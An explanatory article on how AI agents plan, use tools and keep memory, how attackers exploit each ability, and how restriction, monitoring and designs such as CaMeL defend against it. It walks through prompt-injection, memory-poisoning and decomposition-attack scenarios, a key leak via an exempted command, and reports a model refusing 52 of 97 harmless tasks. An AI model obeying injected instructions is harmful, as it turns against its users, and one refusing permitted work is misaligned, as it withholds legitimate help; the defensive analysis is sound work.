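# Task decomposition, tool use and persistent memory in AI agents: uses, abuses and defences

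## How agents plan, act and remember, and how each ability can be abused

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses actions, carries them out through software tools and reads the results. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, but an agent asked to collect quotes for a machine part can search for suppliers, write to them, file their replies in a spreadsheet and return to the job the following week. This relies on task decomposition, which splits a goal into smaller steps; tools, which let the model act on other software; and persistent context, which carries information from one session to the next.

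Attackers can also use an agent's ability to plan, act and remember, either by directing an agent themselves or by taking over one that works for somebody else. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that securing an agent differs from securing a chatbot because agents act with delegated authority, store memories and partial plans, and work among web pages, emails and documents that may contain instructions aimed at the agent rather than its user. Defenders can restrict what agents can do, monitor what they do, or build in records and identities that make their actions traceable. Much of the debate in this field is about how far to rely on each of these defences.

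### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and produces another piece of text. The code around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, turns this into an agent. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the sequence for Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's own computer:

1. The scaffolding assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools with a description of each, some facts about the working environment and the user's request.
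2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request to call a tool, for example to list the files in a folder.
3. If the model has requested a tool, the scaffolding runs it and appends the result to the prompt.
4. The model reads the longer prompt and chooses again.
5. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls before the agent sends its final message. As Bolin points out, a coding agent's main output is often the code it has written or edited on the machine, and a message such as "I added the file" arrives after the file has changed. A safety filter that reads only the final message therefore runs too late to prevent such changes.

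A second consequence for security is that the owner's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a stranger's web page all end up in the same prompt. OpenAI's format gives each message a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) to indicate how much weight the model should give it. But a role is a label that the model has to interpret, and it does not enforce a separation between instructions and data the way a lock keeps a program without the key out of a file.

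### Task decomposition

The user, the agent or a separate orchestrator can split a task into steps. In the simplest arrangement, one agent writes a plan and follows it; Codex has a built-in tool for updating its plan. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes several planning strategies, including revising the steps as new observations come in, separating high-level goals from low-level execution, and backtracking after a failure.

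An orchestrator is an agent that hands steps to other agents, its sub-agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a system of this kind that the company built in 2025. A lead agent analyses the question, chooses a strategy and creates sub-agents to research different parts of the question at the same time. Each sub-agent has its own instructions, searches and evaluates in its own loop, and returns its findings. The lead agent combines them and either creates more sub-agents or stops. Once it stops, another agent matches the claims in the finished text to their sources.

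Anthropic's engineers found that every sub-agent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries to its task. When the lead agent gave a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Early versions of the system also sometimes created 50 sub-agents for a simple query.

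An attacker can also exploit those boundaries. A sub-agent may receive a narrow task without any information about its purpose, and looking up a building's opening hours is the same task whether the person asking is a courier or a burglar. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) treats this as a problem of composition, in which individually safe actions combine into a violation. An attacker can do the same without sub-agents by splitting the task by hand and sending the agent one harmless-looking request after another.

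### Tools and the Model Context Protocol

A tool is any software function that an agent can call, such as one that runs a search, queries a database, sends an email or executes a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), a model without tools suggests a list of steps, the user carries them out one by one, and the model has to guess what happened because it cannot see the results.

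The model never operates a tool directly. It produces a structured request containing the tool's name and the values to pass to it, and the scaffolding executes it. Before that happens, other software can inspect the request, refuse it or refer it to a person. The model's knowledge of a tool comes largely from the written description in the prompt, and that description can be wrong or deliberately misleading. Agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026 with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

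Most of the growth in tools has come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. Before MCP, every pairing of an AI application with an outside program needed its own code. Ten applications and a hundred programs could need up to 1,000 connectors. With a shared standard, each application and each program needs only one, for a total of 110. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) traces the idea to an employee, David Soria Parra, who had tired of copying code between two windows. Anthropic released the protocol as open source in November 2024. The AI application runs an MCP client, and a company that wants agents to be able to use its product runs an MCP server. Anyone can build either.

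In July 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits. *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's directory listed over 950 servers at the time. That month's version of the protocol also changed what outsiders can see of an agent's work. Earlier versions kept a session open between client and server, but each request now stands alone. A server that needs to track something across calls can issue an identifier, which the model sees and passes back. The request's header also contains the tool's name, so a company's gateway can allow or refuse a call without reading the rest of the message.

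Openness is risky because a stranger may have written the MCP server an agent uses. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex, which limits the files and networks a program can reach, covers only the built-in shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. One agent may therefore use both a tightly confined tool and one with weak limits, and the results of both go into the same prompt.

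### Persistent context

An agent has two kinds of memory, which fail in different ways. The first is the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can read and write in total in one pass through the loop. It serves as working memory for the current session. When a long session is about to exceed this limit, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version. Anthropic's research system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), so the lead agent saves its plan outside the context window before it starts work.

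Persistent context is the memory stores, notes, project files, saved instructions and anything else that an agent carries from one session to the next. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a memory store as a collection of text documents that appears to the agent as a folder. The agent reads and writes these documents with the same tools it uses for other files, and several sessions can share one store. Agents can write to a store by default, but developers can make it read-only. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a related feature that lets an agent record what it learns in files and read them back when it needs them, so that they do not take up space in the context window until then.

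Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses both instructions written by people and notes that the model writes for itself after corrections. Both are added to the prompt at the start of every conversation. Anthropic's documentation describes them as "context, not enforced configuration". To guarantee that an action is blocked, a company has to use a hook, which is code that runs before a tool call and can stop it. The model can therefore exceed a payment limit written in a memory file, but not one enforced by the payment system.

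Persistent context is attractive to attackers because it outlasts the session. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false facts or instructions in that context to influence the agent in later sessions. The attacker needs to reach the agent only once, and the damage may occur in a session that involves no attacker.

### Misuse and hijacking

Abuse of agents takes two forms: misuse, in which the agent's user is the attacker, and hijacking, in which an outsider turns the agent against its user or owner. Each has a characteristic technique, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines both formally.

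A decomposition attack is a form of misuse. The user has a harmful goal $h$ and splits it into requests $q_1, \ldots, q_k$. Together the requests achieve the goal, but no single one does:

$$\bigcup_i q_i \models h \quad \text{and} \quad q_i \not\models h \text{ for every } i$$

A filter that checks each request separately can classify every one correctly and still miss an attack split across them. The operators of an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 split their work this way.

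Prompt injection is a form of hijacking in which the user's requests are innocent. The hostile instruction is in something the agent reads while working, such as an email or a tool's output, and the agent follows it as though the user had given it. The whole attack may fit into one message.

Misuse and hijacking require different defences. A company can guard against misuse by vetting its customers or closing accounts whose requests together amount to a burglary. These checks don't detect a hijacked agent, because its user has done nothing wrong. A common precaution against hijacking is to treat all tool output as untrusted data, but this doesn't prevent misuse, because the harmful instructions come from the user, whom the agent is supposed to obey.

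Pramod and colleagues measured this gap by running 17 configurations of monitors over about 6,200 transcripts they had assembled of agents at work. Some transcripts contained decomposition attacks, some contained injections and some were harmless. A monitor is a second system that reads the interaction and flags what looks harmful. They scored the monitors by AUC, where 1 means that a monitor rates every harmful run as more suspicious than every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation fell to 0.52 on injection attacks, while monitors that judged the agent's own actions scored 0.95 on decomposition and 0.99 on injection.

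A likely explanation is that an injected instruction often describes an ordinary action, like forwarding a file or changing an appointment. The action is harmful because the user never asked for it, so content alone gives a monitor little basis for flagging it. The ready-made guard models in the test also had no category for an agent that follows an injected instruction. A language model wrote much of the transcripts, including simulated tool results, so the exact scores may not carry over to real attacks. Still, the result shows that a good score against one form of abuse is no evidence of protection against the other. It also suggests that the gap is avoidable, since one kind of monitor separated harmful from harmless runs for both forms.

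Whether an attack is misuse or hijacking depends on who the attacker is, not on who is harmed. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation has an agent that installs software updates. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. This is misuse, even though the victim is the organisation that owns the agent.

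### The procurement agent and the confused deputy

Another hypothetical case in the guidance combines most of these elements. An organisation deploys an agent to handle procurement approvals and communication with vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract repositories, and it never reviews those permissions again once the agent is in service. Other agents gradually start to depend on what the procurement agent produces and accept its actions without checking them. Then an attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that everybody had considered low-risk.

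The tool itself could do little damage, but the attacker now inherits the privileges of the agent that uses it. By sending the agent carefully crafted requests, the attacker can change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do, without setting off an alert or breaking into the financial system.

Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy. A deputy is a program that holds authority on behalf of others, and it is confused when someone without that authority gets the program to use it for them. The financial system checks that the procurement agent may approve a payment, but not on whose behalf the agent is acting. The audit log correctly records that the procurement agent approved the payment, so the entry looks legitimate and delays detection. The pattern also occurs without hijacking, as when the insider had the firewall logs deleted by an agent with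 more rights than the insider had.

Three additions to the scenario, one for each capability, illustrate other routes the attack could take. They do not come from the guidance.

*Task decomposition (illustration).* In this example of misuse, an employee authorised to use the procurement agent wants to divert money to a company they secretly own. Over two weeks, the employee asks the agent to register a new supplier, draw up a contract on standard terms, record a delivery and match an invoice to it. The agent does each of these tasks many times a day for honest colleagues. Only someone who saw all four requests and knew who owned the supplier would recognise the fraud.

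Suppose an outsider sends an organisation a quotation with an instruction hidden in the document. The agent opens it with its document reader, treats the instruction as part of its task and uses its access to the financial system to change a genuine supplier's bank details. The attack requires both tools. An agent that couldn't change payment records would be unable to carry out the instruction, and one that never opened mail from strangers wouldn't see it.

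*Persistent context (illustration).* The hidden instruction leads the agent to save a note that a certain supplier has already passed its checks, rather than to make a payment. The session ends, and somebody deletes the quotation that contained the instruction. A month later a different employee asks the agent to clear a backlog of invoices, and the agent reads its note and skips the check. Anyone who examines that later session will find an innocent request from an honest user and an agent that acted on its own records.

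### Restrict, monitor, instrument

Restricting a capability means removing it, narrowing it or limiting who may use it. The guiding idea is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task needs. Under this principle, the procurement agent could prepare payments but not approve them, so an attacker who took it over could not approve them either.

Monitoring means judging an agent's activity as it happens or afterwards, and stopping or escalating what looks harmful. The procurement agent would keep its access, but a second system would hold an unusual payment or contract change until a person had reviewed it. Such a system also holds some legitimate payments. Whether an organisation can tolerate this depends largely on the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless activity that the system flags.

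Instrumenting an agent means building in records, identities, origin labels and decoys that make its actions visible and attributable. Each of the procurement agent's actions would carry a record of the person, tool or document that prompted it, so an investigator could trace a fraudulent approval back to the compromised tool.

A single product can serve more than one of these purposes. Anthropic's memory stores, for example, have a read-only setting, which restricts the agent, and keep an unalterable version of every change, which instruments it. Most organisations combine the three responses, and the Five Eyes agencies recommend measures of all three kinds. The dispute is over which to rely on most. A restriction on the procurement agent holds even if nobody recognises the attack, but it takes the same ability away from the honest staff who wanted the agent. A monitor lets them keep that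 ability, as long as it can distinguish fraudulent payments from real ones. Records alone do not stop a payment, but without them the monitor and the investigator may be unable to tell whose instruction the agent was following.

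## What legitimate users gain from each capability

How much a restriction harms honest users depends on how much they gained from the lost capability. The most direct way to measure that gain is to give one model the same tasks with and without the capability and compare the results. AI developers publish such comparisons for tools and sometimes for teams of agents, but rarely for memory. They mostly test their own products, often on exam questions or web searches. Evidence from workplaces covers more realistic jobs, but agents there usually have planning, tools and memory together, so it is hard to tell which of them helped.

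### Tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. Developers often test a model on it both with and without tools, and R&D World (2026) collected the results for several models from Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
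| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |

Among these four models, those that scored higher without tools gained less from them, probably because a stronger model already knows much of what a weaker one has to look up. Someone using Opus 4.8 without tools would have gained 9.2 points on this exam by switching to Mythos 5, still without tools, and 8.1 points by giving Opus 4.8 tools. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the two companies may have set up their tests differently.

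*Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of the test set-up for Mythos Preview, lists web search, page retrieval and code execution as tools. It also describes a feature that condensed the model's working text every 50,000 tokens, which let a run continue for up to 3 million tokens. Some of Mythos Preview's 7.9-point gain may therefore come from being able to work for longer. Search also creates a risk of cheating, because people discuss the exam's questions online. Anthropic blocked known sources of this kind, had another model read every transcript for signs of a leaked answer, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. Without these precautions, some of the apparent gain would have come from finding leaked answers, which doesn't help a user with a new question.

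Tools can add more when the answer has to be worked out from a file. The GDP.pdf benchmark consists of 100 real-world tasks involving PDF documents. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that Fable 5 scored 72.7% on it in an internal test set-up and 87.6% with Python tools, which let a model write and run small programs. The tools removed more than half of the errors. Python tools also helped every model on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design. This kind of gain may last longer as models improve, because knowing more facts does little to help a model add up a table in a document it has never seen.

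Agents cannot do many of the jobs companies want them for without tools. A model that cannot edit files, for example, cannot move a company's software to a new framework, so the alternative is people doing it by hand. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it relayed a report from the payments company Stripe that the agent had completed a migration across a 50-million-line codebase in one day. Stripe estimated that a whole team would have needed more than two months. Mythos 5 used protein design and bioinformatics software without human help, choosing the binding sites, selecting and running the programs, and recovering from failed attempts. Anthropic says that it matched or beat skilled human operators, and that nine of the 14 protein targets yielded strong drug candidates.

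Both examples come from companies with an interest in the result, and the two months at Stripe are an estimate of work that nobody did. But even heavily discounted, either gain is far larger than a few points on an exam. Defenders who remove an agent's search tool can therefore have a very different effect on legitimate users from those who remove its ability to change files.

### Task decomposition

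On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, Mythos 5 answered 88.0% of the questions correctly as a single agent and 93.3% as a team, according to scores collected by R&D World. Opus 4.8 went from 84.3% to 88.5%. Using a team cut wrong answers by 44% for Mythos 5 and by 27% for Opus 4.8. Here too, a better model helped about as much as using a team, since a single Mythos 5 agent scored within half a point of a team of Opus 4.8 agents.

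Teams also use more computing power. In a 2025 account of the company's research system, Anthropic's engineers wrote that a single agent used about four times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as one agent. If the same ratio held for Mythos 5 on BrowseComp, a team would use as many tokens on 100 questions as a single agent would on 375, and would answer 5.3 more of the 100 correctly than a single agent. Each additional correct answer would then take as many tokens as a single agent uses on about 52 questions. A law firm checking a company before a merger might gladly pay for that, but someone looking for a restaurant would not.

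The same engineers found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in BrowseComp scores in their tests. Some of the gain may therefore come from doing more searching rather than from dividing the labour. A fairer test would let a single agent use as many tokens as the team.

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1995, in 129 pages that took other mathematicians months to verify. The new proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the proof took 11 days and contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

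Martin (2026) explains in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that dozens of agents and one researcher did the work together. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements an agent has split it into. Any agent could ask which unproved pieces were ready to work on. Each piece had its own file, so many agents could work at once without overwriting one another's work.

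Formal proofs suit this approach unusually well because the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects every piece, so one agent can build on another's result without trusting it. Few office jobs have such a checker, so if one sub-agent misreads a contract, the lead agent may carry the mistake into its final report.

The project was also expensive. The agents produced roughly 6 billion output tokens. At $40 per million, the price of Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), that would come to about $240,000, without counting the text the agents read. (They actually ran on an internal research model, for which there is no public price.)

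In November Anthropic repeated the exercise with 1,000 agents running an early version of Fable 5.2. The agents had general-purpose tools and a shared database instead of Prove2Me, and no researcher directed them. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers. They finished in 28.7 hours with a third of the output tokens, and the proof was a seventh as long. This doesn't show that more agents work faster, because the model was also newer and the agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas (smaller proved results) from the September proof.

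Martin also reports that a team was limited to about 100 agents when they all shared one machine. Even at that size, the engineers had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Each agent in the November run therefore had its own virtual machine.

Neither project ran a single agent alone for comparison, so we can't tell how much the division of labour helped. They do show that a team of agents can finish a job of this size, which a benchmark of short questions can't show. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with well-defined requests and results. They have more trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. The Fermat runs were of the first kind,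 as are most jobs that a user gives to an orchestrator, so the result probably extends to those jobs.

### Persistent context

In the November run the agents used the shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work, which kept a thousand of them working on the same project. There is much less evidence on whether an agent does better with notes from its own earlier sessions.

In one test of memory, Anthropic had its models play Slay the Spire, a deck-building card game, with and without files for keeping notes. The files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times more often. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the underlying scores, so the improvement could be large for both models or small for both.

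If this result holds more widely, stronger models gain more from memory, whereas on Humanity's Last Exam they gained less from tools. That would make sense, because a memory store is only as good as the notes the model writes and the use it makes of them later, while a search engine returns the same pages to every model. Honest users would then gain more from memory with each generation of models, and lose more if it were taken away.

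One game is limited evidence for that conclusion, and Slay the Spire is a favourable case for memory because its rules stay the same. A lesson from one attempt is still true in the next. In an office, suppliers change their prices and colleagues change jobs, so an agent that relies on last year's notes may do worse than one that starts fresh. A more useful test would follow agents through many sessions of ordinary work and measure both the time saved and the mistakes caused by outdated notes.

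### What happens at work

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined how organisations build agents for real users, using 20 in-depth interviews with deployment teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had worked on deployed agents. It found that practitioners make agents reliable mainly through the design of the whole system, rather than through advances in algorithms. An agent's value therefore depends partly on the software, checks and working practices around the model, and two companies that buy the same agent may get very different results. The study didn't compare agents with and without a given capability, so it can't measure how much any one capability contributes.

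Agents are completing a larger share of OpenAI researchers' tasks without human help, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which covers OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

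The type of task made an even bigger difference. From August to mid-October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code to run and serve models.

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. Someone who learns that agents are good at watching training runs will give them more of that work, which raises the success rate even if the agents have not improved. In the company's September report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, and high-level planning made up only a small part of what the agents did. The Rundown AI adds that OpenAI's charts left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Researchers who ran experiments also ran more of them than ever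 in August, but they had much more computing power by then, so the agents alone don't explain the increase.

The researchers clearly find the agents valuable. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. When OpenAI asked what they would hypothetically give up to keep frontier coding agents, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. This comes closer than the success rates to measuring what people would lose without their agents. But it covers planning, tools and memory together, and people who build AI for a living are probably its keenest users.

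Another employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, got less favourable results when it tried six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This is compatible with OpenAI's figures, because a researcher who delegates a task has already picked out a piece of work that an agent can probably manage, and can step in if it goes wrong. An agent can therefore save its user hours even if it would be a poor substitute for a colleague.

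Randomised trials avoid the problem of people choosing which tasks to delegate. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by the evaluation group METR, gave every participant eight hours of active work to make the same training script run faster. It randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compared two models, it doesn't separate the effects of individual capabilities. To do that, researchers could give everyone the same model and randomly choose who gets a memory store or the ability to create sub-agents.

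## The case for restricting what agents can do

Companies that see gains like these may be tempted to give their agents broad access. People who favour restriction argue that a model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from a stranger's. If so, training an agent to obey the right person cannot make it safe, and developers have to limit what it can do.

David C argues for restricting agents in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, by comparing the two attacks. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form that expects data such as a name, and the database runs it. Programmers solved the problem with parameterised queries, which separate commands from data in advance. Language models have no equivalent, because they only predict the next token from all the text before it, whether that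 text is an order or a quotation. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can make prompt injection rarer and limit the damage, but they may never eliminate it, so a language model may be a poor choice for a job that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

By this reasoning, filters are not enough. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that vendors advertise products that catch 95% of attacks, which would be a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. Real attackers also learn from their failures. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, cites an experiment in which Nasr and colleagues got past twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

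*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. A gatekeeper outside the model checks every requested action against a policy and blocks any that the policy forbids. The check is the same whether a bad request came from a hidden instruction or the model's own mistake. The researchers, from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and two security groups, analysed eleven attacks on real products. In all eleven, information went somewhere it should not have, and in at least six the agent had more access than its task required.

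### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

Government security agencies take a similar view in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. They sort the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its job requires, like the procurement agent.
- Design and configuration risks come from an insecure set-up, such as one that checks permissions only at start-up.
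- Behaviour risks include unintended ways of reaching a goal. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. One agent may invent a result that the next accepts as true.
- Accountability risks arise when a chain of agents and scattered logs make it hard to find out what caused an error.

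The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since a simpler solution, or dropping the task, may be safer. Organisations that deploy agents should expand their access in phases. A person should approve any action where a mistake would have serious consequences, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

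The agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. This is another reason to let the procurement agent prepare payments but not approve them, because an employee can delete a bad draft but may never get the money back once it has been paid.

The guidance also recommends continuous monitoring of prompts, tool calls and memory, and readable logs that agents cannot alter. A person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. This review would have stopped the insider who had the update agent clean up the firewall logs.

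The agencies don't estimate how much harm their advice would prevent or how much useful work it would rule out. Taken literally, it would exclude some of the most valuable uses of agents, such as Stripe's migration of 50 million lines of code, which was not a low-risk task for a payments company. Technical restrictions are meant to recover some of that value by limiting particular actions instead of whole jobs.

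### Checking permission at every call

Least privilege is much older than AI agents, but agents make it harder to apply. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anybody installs it. An agent might summarise a contract and later pay an invoice. Permissions that cover both tasks give the agent more access than it needs for either one, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that policies have to change with the task.

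One of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios shows the danger of checking authorisation too rarely. A customer-support agent uses another company's scheduling component, which received broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component. Because the agent still relies on the earlier authorisation, the attacker can reach account-management functions, and then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The guidance recommends checking identity and authorisation again at each request, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them.

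These checks have to cover what a call does as well as which tool it uses. Claude Code used to require human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but exempted a network-diagnostic command. An attack used that exemption to leak secret keys. A policy that also checked the command's arguments could have allowed ordinary diagnostics and blocked the leak.

Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 harmless tasks in simulated email, banking, Slack and travel systems, with attacks hidden in some of the data. Progent, which enforces privilege rules on tool calls, cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, according to figures cited in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's whole goal.

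Each task still needs its own policy. Users describe what they want in ordinary language, and software has to turn that into precise permissions. If it misreads "sort out the Harlow invoice" as permission to edit Harlow's bank details, the gatekeeper will allow the edit.

### Keeping dangerous abilities apart

A cruder approach, which avoids writing a new policy for every task, is to deny an agent at least one part of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent with all three into finding private data and sending it out, but this kind of theft fails if any one is missing.

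Users can easily assemble the combination by accident with MCP, because it lets them connect tools from many sources. Willison's example is a GitHub MCP server that had all three abilities by itself. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code repositories and publish what it found there.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

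- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

Property C is broader than its equivalent in Willison's trifecta, which concerns only data theft. This matters for the procurement agent because a hijacked agent can do harm by changing a supplier's bank details, without sending out any private data.

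Under Meta's rule, a research assistant can browse freely and fill in web forms if it has no access to the user's private data. A coding agent can change internal systems if it reads only trusted material. An agent that needs all three properties should not operate autonomously, and a person or another reliable check must validate its actions.

An agent may also switch between configurations during a session. For example, it could research a topic on the open web and then read internal files, provided it permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens them.

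Dongol has produced a computer-checked proof about a similar switch. He compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same rules but never obeys untrusted content. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be two possible values of the user's private data, such as two different account numbers. The agent is relatively secure if, for every such pair,

$$s_1 \not\sim_{\text{agent}} s_2 \;\Rightarrow\; s_1 \not\sim_{\text{reference}} s_2$$

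where $\not\sim$ means that the attacker can tell the two values apart. An injection therefore counts as a leak only if it reveals something that the attacker could not have learnt from the agent's normal work. If an assistant sends its owner's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injection that extracts the calendar reveals nothing new. An injection that extracts a password-reset code does.

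Dongol proves that an agent meets this standard if, by the time it first reads untrusted content, it has permanently lost access to every tool an injection could call. An agent that locks its email tool only after reading a hostile message can still obey the message before the lock takes effect. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call, and it covers only leaks, so it doesn't rule out a fraudulent payment that reveals nothing.

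The rule also prevents the agent from doing any task that requires it to reply after reading an email. Human approval can make these tasks possible again, but the user has to approve the exact message. If the user only approves the next use of the email tool, an injected instruction can cause the agent to use that approval to send private data, and the user's own reply then fails.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

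Developers don't need to remove a whole tool if the agent can keep untrusted data from determining how the tool is used. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system based on this idea. CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use one model for planning and another for reading untrusted data.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example in which an agent has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. CaMeL handles it as follows:

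1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message. It has not seen anything in the channel.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. The interpreter stores the channel's messages in a variable whose contents the privileged model never sees.
4. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address in a fixed format.
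5. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it. Values computed from the address inherit these labels.
6. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its inputs and their labels and then allows or denies the call.

An instruction hidden in the channel can't add a step, because the program was finished before any model read the channel. It might still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The labels and policies are meant to catch this, for example by blocking the sending of confidential material to an address from an untrusted source.

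*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested the design on a version of AgentDojo in which an orchestrator delegates work to two to four sub-agents. The researchers ran 949 attacks on each model in each set-up without data policies, so the results measure only the effect of separating planning from reading. Giving every agent its own CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

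The remaining attacks all crossed from one agent to another. An orchestrator copied text from a web page into its instructions to a sub-agent, which treated the text as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues addressed this with multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data through separate channels and bars tool output from the instructions, and no attack succeeded against it.

| Model | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL | Successful attacks, no CaMeL |
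|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

The task figures come from runs without attacks. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks even though they were harmless, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks, and its figures exclude those tasks.

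Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs a second one can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for that. Stronger models write programs that cover more cases, which probably explains why GPT-4.1 lost more than two-thirds of its successes under multi-CaMeL while GPT-5.5 lost about a quarter.

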